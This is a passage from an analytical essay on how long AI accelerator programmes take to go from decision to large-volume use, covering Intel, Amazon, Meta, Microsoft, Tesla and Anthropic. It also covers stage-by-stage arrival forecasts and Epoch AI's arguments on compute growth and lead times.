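Gaudi was already a working chip when Intel bought it, and Groq 3 was nearly one when Nvidia made its deal. But cloud customers couldn't rent Gaudi until Amazon began offering it in October 2021, 22 months after the purchase and a few months later than Amazon had planned. A finished chip therefore doesn't guarantee a quick launch. Nvidia could sell Groq 3 as an addition to racks its customers were already ordering, whereas Intel had to persuade customers to move whole training jobs to a new chip with new software.

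Intel changed direction again in February 2022, when it announced Falcon Shores, a chip planned for 2024 that would combine a CPU and a GPU in one package. In 2023 it removed the CPU and postponed the chip to 2025, and in January 2025 it decided to use Falcon Shores only for internal tests. Gaudi 3 had come out in the meantime, but Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024, probably in part because customers knew it planned to replace Gaudi with a different kind of chip.

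Intel is now developing Jaguar Shores, a successor to Falcon Shores for complete racks. In October 2025 it also announced Crescent Island, an inference GPU that uses cheaper memory than HBM, and said customers would receive samples in the second half of 2026. In the ten years since it bought Nervana, Intel has started at least four lines of data-centre AI chips, none of which has become a serious rival to Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

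Intel had enough money and engineers, but each time it changed plans, it lost some of the software and customer trust it had built up with the previous chip. As a result, it kept paying for the early years of a programme without reaching the later ones.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all took a long time to get from a first chip to one they used in large numbers.

Amazon was the most patient. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, announced the Inferentia inference chip in November 2018 and let customers rent it a year later. Trainium followed in 2022, and Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024. By October 2025 Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in the cluster that Anthropic uses. This very large deployment came almost seven years after Amazon announced Inferentia, but only 10 months after Trainium2's general release.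 Amazon's engineers had several earlier chips to learn from, and Anthropic had committed to using Trainium2.

Meta designed its first MTIA chip in 2020 and presented it in May 2023. By April 2024 it was running a second version in production in 16 data-centre regions, less than nine months after receiving the first chips of that version. Meta had made the second version compatible with code written for the first, so its engineers could start running real traffic on it within days. By March 2026, when Meta announced four more generations, it had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in use.

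Microsoft started its chip programme in 2019 and announced Maia 100 in November 2023. That chip never served production AI at scale. Maia 200 arrived in January 2026, at least six months late and 26 months after Maia 100. Like Google, Microsoft had huge internal demand, but most of it came from models that OpenAI had developed on Nvidia's GPUs.

### What made the short lags short

Firms save the most time when they start from an existing design. Nvidia waited 8 months for a chip that was already at tape-out, and Google took about 12 months to upgrade TPU v2. The median time from decision to first use is 39 months, or 45 without Groq 3 and Gaudi, whose designs already existed at the time of purchase.

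An existing team helps less than one might expect. Google built TPU v1 in 15 months while still hiring, whereas Intel had all of Nervana's engineers and took 39. Google's chip was simpler and did only inference. Its one customer also knew exactly which networks the chip would run, while Nervana's chip had to compete for outside buyers against GPUs that were improving quickly. Experienced engineers are still useful, because a firm without them may well need an extra stepping or a second chip to get the design right.

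Once a chip works, committed demand seems to matter most. The first two Trainium generations show that offering a chip for rent doesn't guarantee heavy use, which came within a year of Anthropic's commitment. A firm that designs the chip and runs the models can provide that commitment itself, but only if its model developers agree to switch to the chip.

Software explains much of the remaining difference. Meta's compatible second chip was serving 16 regions in nine months, while Gaudi took 22 months after Intel bought Habana just to reach its first big cloud. AI can now write many of the kernels, as it did for Jalapeño, so software should delay new chips less. No programme that reached volume before 2026 had that help.

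Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes, especially since firms with good software often also have good teams and plenty of demand. The comparisons are more useful for spotting programmes that are likely to be slow because they have a new team, a new design and no committed buyer.

### Cancelled and late programmes

Firms cancelled or dropped 4 of the 13 programmes in the table, or 31%: Nervana, Falcon Shores, Rubin CPX and the original Dojo. Three more (Gaudi, Groq 3 and AI5) missed dates that their makers or customers set. That makes 7 of the 13, or 54%, late or cancelled. Google announced TPU v1 and v2 only once they were running, so they had no public deadline to miss. Excluding them raises the share to 64%.

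The 39-month median covers only the nine chips that reached a first use. Four of them (44%) did so within three years. Including Falcon Shores, Rubin CPX and AI5, which have decision dates but no first use, lowers the rate to 4 in 12, or 33%. Even 33% is generous, because Nervana and Dojo count as having reached first use although their owners later gave up on them.

Some failures never become public because a firm can cancel a secret project without announcing it, whereas a secret success like TPU v1 eventually becomes famous. If these companies had secretly cancelled five more chips, the cancellation rate would be 50% instead of 31%.

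The sample also includes many rich companies. Jouppi and colleagues report that venture investors put $1.5 billion into 45 AI chip start-ups in the 18 months after Google revealed the TPU, and that the number of such companies eventually passed 100. The first 45 received an average of $33 million each, far less than an advanced chip costs to design today. The Chip Letter predicts that most of the new accelerators will fail. A forecaster who hears of a start-up's first chip should therefore assume a much lower chance of success than the table suggests.

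### Tesla's moving dates

Tesla's AI5, a chip for cars and robots, has a particularly well-documented series of delays. Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) lists the promises:

| Date | Tesla's statement about AI5 |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | In cars in the second half of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Design "finished" |
| November 2025 | Volume production in mid-2027 |
| January 2026 | Design "almost done" |
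| April 2026 | Taped out |

In the 22 months between Tesla's first promise and the tape-out, the expected date for large volumes moved back by 18 to 24 months, so at tape-out large volumes were still about as far away as Tesla had first claimed. The nine months from "finished" to tape-out are as long as OpenAI counts for the whole design of Jalapeño.

Even the tape-out date is uncertain. Musk's photograph shows a packaged chip surrounded by memory, with a label that Mujtaba (2026), in *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*, reads as the last full week of March 2026. Mujtaba takes this as the tape-out date, but such labels normally show when a chip was packaged. Either the chip was a mock-up, or the design had gone to the factory months earlier and the April announcement was about the first chips made from it.

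A cloud company can start using a new chip with one rack, but Tesla needs several hundred thousand finished boards before it can switch its car production to AI5. A few early chips therefore don't help it much.

The next chip, AI6, is also behind schedule. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's AI Hardware Push* (2026) reported that Musk hoped to tape it out in December 2026. Samsung will make it on a 2-nanometre process under a $16.5 billion contract. Electrek says that low yields on that process have already delayed the chip by about six months and that mass production will start in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. It also says that car chips usually take 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, which would put AI6 in volume production between December 2027 and June 2028.

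Byrne reported in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla was deploying its first Dojo training systems and expected them to match more than 25,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Tesla closed the programme in August 2025 and revived it the following January. In November 2026 it presented a new roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. The next training chip, D3, will use several dies with stacked HBM instead of relying mainly on SRAM as the first Dojo did. This design is close to what everyone else builds and is probably better, but Tesla can reuse less of its earlier work.

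The same roadmap renames AI6 as SI6, with a promised 80 times the computing power of the fourth-generation chip now in Tesla's cars. Given AI5's history, the roadmap's dates deserve less trust than those of a company that usually ships on time.

### Anthropic's first chip

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026 it was considering its own chip but had no design or dedicated team, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explores Custom AI Chip Development* (2026). By July it had begun early work and talked to Samsung about manufacturing, according to Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. It still had no final design and might drop the idea, according to Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026).

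On August 5 Anthropic confirmed that it planned to develop a chip alongside its future models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) says the company was hiring processor designers and verification engineers. One job advertisement describes simulated environments in which Claude could learn to check chip designs, so Anthropic evidently hopes to shorten verification.

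The decision therefore dates from between April and August 2026. Anthropic was then at roughly the stage OpenAI had reached in mid-2024, when OpenAI started hiring its chip team. Anthropic has some of the advantages that shortened other projects, including its own enormous demand for chips and experience of running Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs. But it also has a new team and a new design, which are both common causes of delay.

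Anthropic's choice of factory could also delay its chip. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* reports that Samsung will use the same generation of process that has delayed Tesla's AI6. If Samsung improves its yields for Tesla first, Anthropic may benefit. If it doesn't, Anthropic could have a finished design and still wait for usable chips.

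## Forecasting hardware from known lags

Anthropic's chip has no tape-out date yet, so anyone who wants to know when it will matter has to estimate from how long earlier chips took. The simplest method is to add up the stages:

$$\text{arrival date} = \text{decision date} + \text{design} + \text{production ramp} + \text{deployment}$$

Design ends at tape-out. The ramp ends when factories are making the chip in large numbers, and deployment ends when those chips are running in data centres. The forecast gives the length of each stage as a range of months. It also needs a probability of cancellation, because the firm may cancel the chip.

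### A chip begun in December 2026

Suppose a firm starts a chip in December 2026, and design takes 9 to 24 months, the ramp 12 to 24 months, and deployment 3 to 12 months. The whole process would then take 24 to 60 months, ending between December 2028 and December 2031.

Adding the extremes like this overstates the spread, because the chip reaches either end only if all three stages take their shortest or longest possible times. If the stages are independent and every duration within a range is equally likely, each stage has a 10% chance of finishing in the fastest tenth of its range, but the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. The average total is 42 months, which puts the chip's arrival in June 2030. In 90% of cases the total is between 32 and 52 months, so the chip arrives between August 2029 and April 2031, a window of 20 months instead of 36.

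The stages aren't fully independent. A new team that struggles with the design may also need an extra stepping, and a firm that runs short of money will be slow at every stage. If the stages always ran fast or slow together, the 90% range would be 26 to 58 months, almost as wide as the range from adding up each stage's extremes. The right range is somewhere between this one and the one that assumes independence.

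### Fitting the ranges to real chips

Some of those ranges need adjusting, including the 9 to 24 months for design. Nine months is OpenAI's figure for Jalapeño, but the design took 16 months counting from the first hiring. The upper limit of 24 months is too low for a new team. The median time from decision to first use is 39 months, and recent chips needed or planned 8 to 13 months after tape-out, which leaves 26 to 31 months before it.

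The estimate of 12 to 24 months for the ramp fits the evidence well, since Rubin reached large volume within 14 months of tape-out and OpenAI plans for 25. CoreWeave now installs GPUs within weeks, so deployment can take less than three months. It takes as long as a year mainly when the building isn't ready, and a firm can construct the building while it designs the chip.

| Months | Starting ranges | Established chipmaker | New team |
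|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9–24 | 16–24 | 16–36 |
| Production ramp | 12–24 | 12–16 | 14–25 |
| Deployment | 3–12 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Sum of the extremes | 24–60 | 29–46 | 31–67 |
| 90% range, if independent | 32–52 | 33–42 | 38–60 |
| Average arrival, for a December 2026 start | June 2030 | January 2030 | January 2031 |

The adjusted ranges are based on a handful of chips and some judgement, so differences of two or three months mean little. For Anthropic, the new-team column gives large-volume use between August 2029 and June 2031, counting from June 2026, the middle of the period in which it made its decision.

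The chance of survival multiplies the probability, and leaves the date alone:

$$P(\text{in use by date } t) = s \times P(\text{total duration} \le t - \text{decision date})$$

With the 31% cancellation rate found earlier, $s$ is 0.69. A new team that starts in December 2026 then has about a 34% chance of large-volume use by January 2031 and a 66% chance by December 2031. If secret cancellations bring the true cancellation rate to 50%, those chances fall to 25% and 48%. Even 0.69 is probably too high, because a chip can survive without reaching large volumes, as Microsoft's first Maia did.

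Tape-out improves the forecast more than any other milestone. The stage whose length varies most is over by then, so a new team's remaining time is 17 to 29 months in 90% of cases. Reaching tape-out also rules out many of the ways a project can fail.

### Supply that firms have already settled

By these figures, even an established chipmaker that starts a design today has only a 5% chance of getting it into large-volume use before September 2029. Nearly all the AI chips that data centres install in 2027 and 2028 will therefore come from designs that already exist.

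Firms have also placed many of the orders. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November. That is about five times its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, though not all the commitments are for making chips. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal 2028, which starts at the end of January, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). A company can give such a forecast a year ahead partly because it knows how much supply it has reserved.

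Chips on sale today also reflect what their designers believed years ago. Rubin taped out in October 2025. If its design took the usual 18 to 24 months, Nvidia began it between October 2023 and April 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Those models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which requires far more decode. Nvidia could still adjust Rubin's memory speed after that, but it had already chosen the basic architecture. Its December 2025 deal for Groq's decode chip looks like a response to what it had learned since.

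A forecaster therefore can't conclude much from the absence of a certain kind of chip. If several firms decided this autumn that models in 2030 will need a very different processor, the public might see only job advertisements until 2028.

### What could still change the next two years

A firm can buy a design that someone else has nearly finished. Nvidia's Groq deal led to full production in eight months, which no forecast based on Nvidia's own roadmap would have included. AMD's purchase of Taalas could have a similar effect. Forecasters can allow for such deals by tracking start-ups that are close to tape-out, since a buyer with money and customers can remove most of the remaining delay.

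Software can speed up chips that are already installed. Software updates made GB300 up to 2.7 times faster between two MLPerf rounds, a gain as large as that from many new hardware generations. These gains are largest soon after a chip's release and shrink as the kernels approach the hardware's limits.

An AI developer can also grow by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Epoch AI reports, which is more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If two firms with a 20% share quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, their share after five years is

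$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^5 \approx 84\%$$

So the leading developers could grow faster than the chip industry for several years, but not much longer. After that, their growth would depend on how many chips the factories make.

Faster design would matter mostly after 2028. Peddie reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from a new TPU every two years to two in one year, and that its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, expects the pace to increase. But Google may be running more designs in parallel rather than finishing each one faster. If AI halved a new team's design time, the average arrival date for its hardware would move from January 2031 to December 2029. A design finished in eight months would still need at least 15 more months for the ramp and deployment, so the earliest arrival date would be November 2028.

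### Extending a trend or reading the roadmap

Two common ways to forecast hardware are to extend a past trend and to list the chips that firms plan to release and estimate when each will arrive. The two methods can give very different answers, for example about the price of computing power.

Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing power each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The 49% figure combines growth of only 6% a year until mid-2024 with a rough doubling each year after that.

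A forecaster who extended the 6% trend in the middle of 2024 would have expected performance per dollar to rise 9% by the end of 2025. Epoch's figures imply that it rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. A forecast based on Nvidia's roadmap would have been much closer. Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024, and a GB200 offers about twice the performance per dollar of an H100. Since Nvidia received most of the spending, average performance per dollar was likely to double once buyers switched. This forecast would have missed the GB300, which accounts for most of the remaining gain, and the three-month delay caused by Blackwell's mask change.

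Assuming that performance per dollar will keep doubling every year would overestimate progress. Two more years of doubling would make chips four times as good per dollar, compared with 2.2 times at 49% a year.

The 49% average covers only one complete change of generation, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty. A longer comparison supports the average, though. GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective:

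$$37^{1/9} \approx 1.49$$

That is also 49% a year, over nine years and several generations.

For the next two years, the roadmap is a better guide than the trend, because the chips exist and their makers have published the specifications. Beyond about three years there is no reliable roadmap, and the trend is still useful but imprecise. Over four years, its confidence interval runs from a gain of 3.4 times to 7.6 times.

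Spending has been easier to extrapolate than performance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the big cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives a rough check on total supply. Nvidia's expected growth of 75% and the 49% trend together give

$$1.75 \times 1.49 \approx 2.6$$

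times as much new computing power a year, close to the recent rate for the industry. The true figure could be lower, because Shilov says that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its prices for fiscal 2028.

### The fast lane

Some forecasters have expected specialised chips to break the trend. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) draws on an argument by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth that computing is splitting into two lanes. A chip designed for one application is worth its cost only if the application is in high demand and repeats the same kind of calculation. Applications that meet both conditions enter the fast lane, where dedicated chips bring rapid gains. The others stay in the slow lane, where gains depend on improvements in general-purpose processors.

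Bitcoin mining is Heim's example of the fast lane. Every miner computes the same function, and mining without dedicated chips stopped being profitable years ago. Heim expected AI to be in the fast lane too, because the market was clearly large enough, but was unsure about the second condition because there was no single "AI function" to build into a chip and AI might be too general for the most specialised designs. Heim thought that if AI systems settled on a few basic operations, progress by orders of magnitude could follow.

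The second condition has since come much closer to being met. Transformers now make up 74% of Google's internal TPU work, and nearly all of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. But Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs, so GPUs also got most of the large gain that Heim described, and dedicated chips kept only a modest lead. A forecaster who adds a future jump from specialisation to the 49% trend would therefore count much of that gain twice. Taalas's chips, which have a single model built into their circuits, are the closest AI equivalent to Bitcoin miners, and they could still produce a jump for models that stay in use long enough.

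Heim also summarises an estimate from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which breaks future gains in operations per dollar down into five factors:

$$3 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 144$$

Cotra expected a 144-fold gain. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs for deep learning a factor of 6. Slower progress contributes two factors of 2, because chipmakers can spread their research costs over more years and buyers can keep each chip for longer. Mass production contributes another factor of 2 by making chips cheaper. She expected the whole gain to take about 20 years, which is 28% a year. At 49% a year, it would take between 12 and 13 years. So far, progress has been faster than she assumed, even though designs haven't settled enough for the three factors of 2 to apply.

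### Epoch's argument that scale brings delay

Faster and cheaper chips don't guarantee that total computing power will keep growing at the same rate. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know what the returns will be, so they are unlikely to increase spending a thousandfold at once. They prefer to invest in steps, waiting for the products of each step before deciding on the next. As the steps get bigger, each one requires something that takes longer to build, so the results arrive later.

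| Main constraint | A developer's investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

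The lead time here is the time from planning an AI project to deploying the product. From the first row to the last, investment grows by a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch therefore estimates that each tenfold rise in investment adds about one year.

Epoch applied this to OpenAI, whose computing hardware was then worth over $15 billion and growing by about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would have one around 2035.

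The size of that shift is surprising at first. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so one might expect a delay of less than two years. Epoch gets five because the delays accumulate. Growth of 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold step, so if OpenAI expands in yearly rounds, each round takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before. Five rounds bring it most of the way to a trillion dollars, and the total delay is

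$$0.34 \times (1+2+3+4+5) \approx 5.1 \text{ years}$$

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every round waits for the previous one. It also depends on the size of the effect. Epoch's essay gives a year per tenfold rise in one place and eight months in another, and Epoch allows that four months is plausible. The same calculation gives a delay of 3.4 years at eight months per tenfold rise and 1.7 years at four.

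Epoch itself raised several objections. Investors may not have to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic value, let them predict returns earlier. Companies can also shorten the lead times, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days, or start some steps before the money arrives, such as applying for permits. A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could shorten the schedule further, and robots might one day speed up construction. Epoch still expected a slowdown, but was less sure how large it would be.

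The claim is about a developer's total stock of computing hardware and doesn't directly apply to the largest training runs. Epoch thought those runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a bigger share of their chips for training.

### How the argument has done so far

OpenAI's growth has sped up since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

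The original essay's figures allow a more direct test. Epoch put OpenAI's spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025. If spending had kept growing 2.2 times a year, it would have reached about $29 billion in mid-2026. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026.

The data for the whole industry fit the argument slightly better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But most of that drop happened before Epoch made its prediction, and it followed an exceptional surge of orders after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, which had no sales yet in the quarter that ended in July.

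Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same pace, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest that Epoch lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. That would lengthen the doubling time to almost 11 months. Another company may still announce a bigger site, but it has little time left to build one, since Epoch estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build.

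Developers seem to have avoided the predicted delay in two ways. They rented data centres that other firms had already built, which has almost no lead time. Their suppliers also paid for each round before seeing the results of the previous one. Nvidia is prepaying for substrate factories that will open in 2028, and chip buyers are already negotiating for 2029. If investors commit that far ahead, longer lead times delay growth once instead of in every round. The trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2032, even if each tenfold rise adds a full year.

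The near-term part of the argument looks wrong for the leading developers. The long-term part is still untested, and some kind of slowdown is hard to avoid. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year from $50 billion, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's capital spending on AI in 2026. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing supply, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

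Money may run short before lead times become the main limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to increase spending faster than their income grows.

### What to count

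The growth rate also depends on what a forecaster counts. Most totals use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates from each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations. For example, an Ironwood counts as 2.3 H100s regardless of its workload.

Peak arithmetic is a poor measure of hardware for running AI agents, because their long conversations strain HBM capacity, as SemiAnalysis explains. In November Epoch published an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips (listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*). By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

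Both figures describe the same chips. If the two rates continued for another year, agent capacity would be 21 times its starting level after two years, and 8-bit computing power only 7 times. That may not happen, because the past year included the move from eight-GPU servers to large racks, and buyers can make that move only once. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the lower figure is better for forecasting the size of training runs.

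Even the higher rate may not meet demand. *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon if these trends continue, mainly for agents with long contexts. The best models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough that those users might hardly notice the difference.

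Counting chips instead of computing power can also mislead. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are more powerful. That quarter's output equaled half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Developers keep using a chip for years after a better one comes out. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was one of the ten largest by training computation when it appeared. For chips since Nvidia's V100, the median is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

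That median is based on only five chip designs. Epoch left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still train more on it. The figure is also slightly too high, since developers usually publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. The median for older chips was shorter, at 2.6 years, but developers then trained on a wider variety of hardware and used each design for far fewer frontier models.

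If the same pattern holds, a chip that goes on sale in 2030 could still be used to train frontier models in late 2033. A design decision made in December 2026 would then still affect the largest models about seven years later. A firm that misjudges future workloads can't correct the mistake quickly, and a much better chip from a competitor won't immediately make installed chips useless.

Old chips become a small part of the world's computing power fairly quickly, because the total grows fast. If the total triples every year, the chips running today will provide a third of it in one year and a ninth in two, even if none are retired. A chip generation's share shrinks more slowly, because its maker keeps selling it after release. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips drop below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after they are introduced.

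### Indicators to watch

A forecaster can update the arrival model as each stage ends. The second column of this table shows roughly how long before large-volume use each event happens.

| Event | Months ahead | Next dated test |
|---|---|---|
| A firm hires a chip design team | 38–60 | Anthropic, hiring since summer 2026: large-volume use between August 2029 and June 2031 |
| Tape-out | 13–31 | Tesla's AI6, which Musk hoped to tape out in December 2026 |
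| A buyer pays for new packaging or substrate capacity | 12–40 | Extra output from Ibiden's Ono plant, first quarter of 2028 |
| First production racks | 4–15 | Jalapeño, by the end of December 2026 |
| A very large site gets power | 0–6 | Hyperion, 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 |
| Chipmakers report quarterly sales | 0 or later | Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027 |

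A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* concluded that advanced packaging and HBM, not processor dies, had limited the production of AI chips in 2025. A forecaster who followed only TSMC's wafer output that year would have expected too many chips. Substrates may be the scarcest part by 2027, so it makes sense to follow orders for packaging, HBM and substrates. These orders are more reliable evidence than a product announcement, because the buyer loses money if the chip doesn't arrive.

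The Jalapeño deadline is only weeks away, but OpenAI could meet it with a single rack of early A0 chips. The B0 chips are a better test, because another revision would probably push most of the planned output from late 2027 into 2028.
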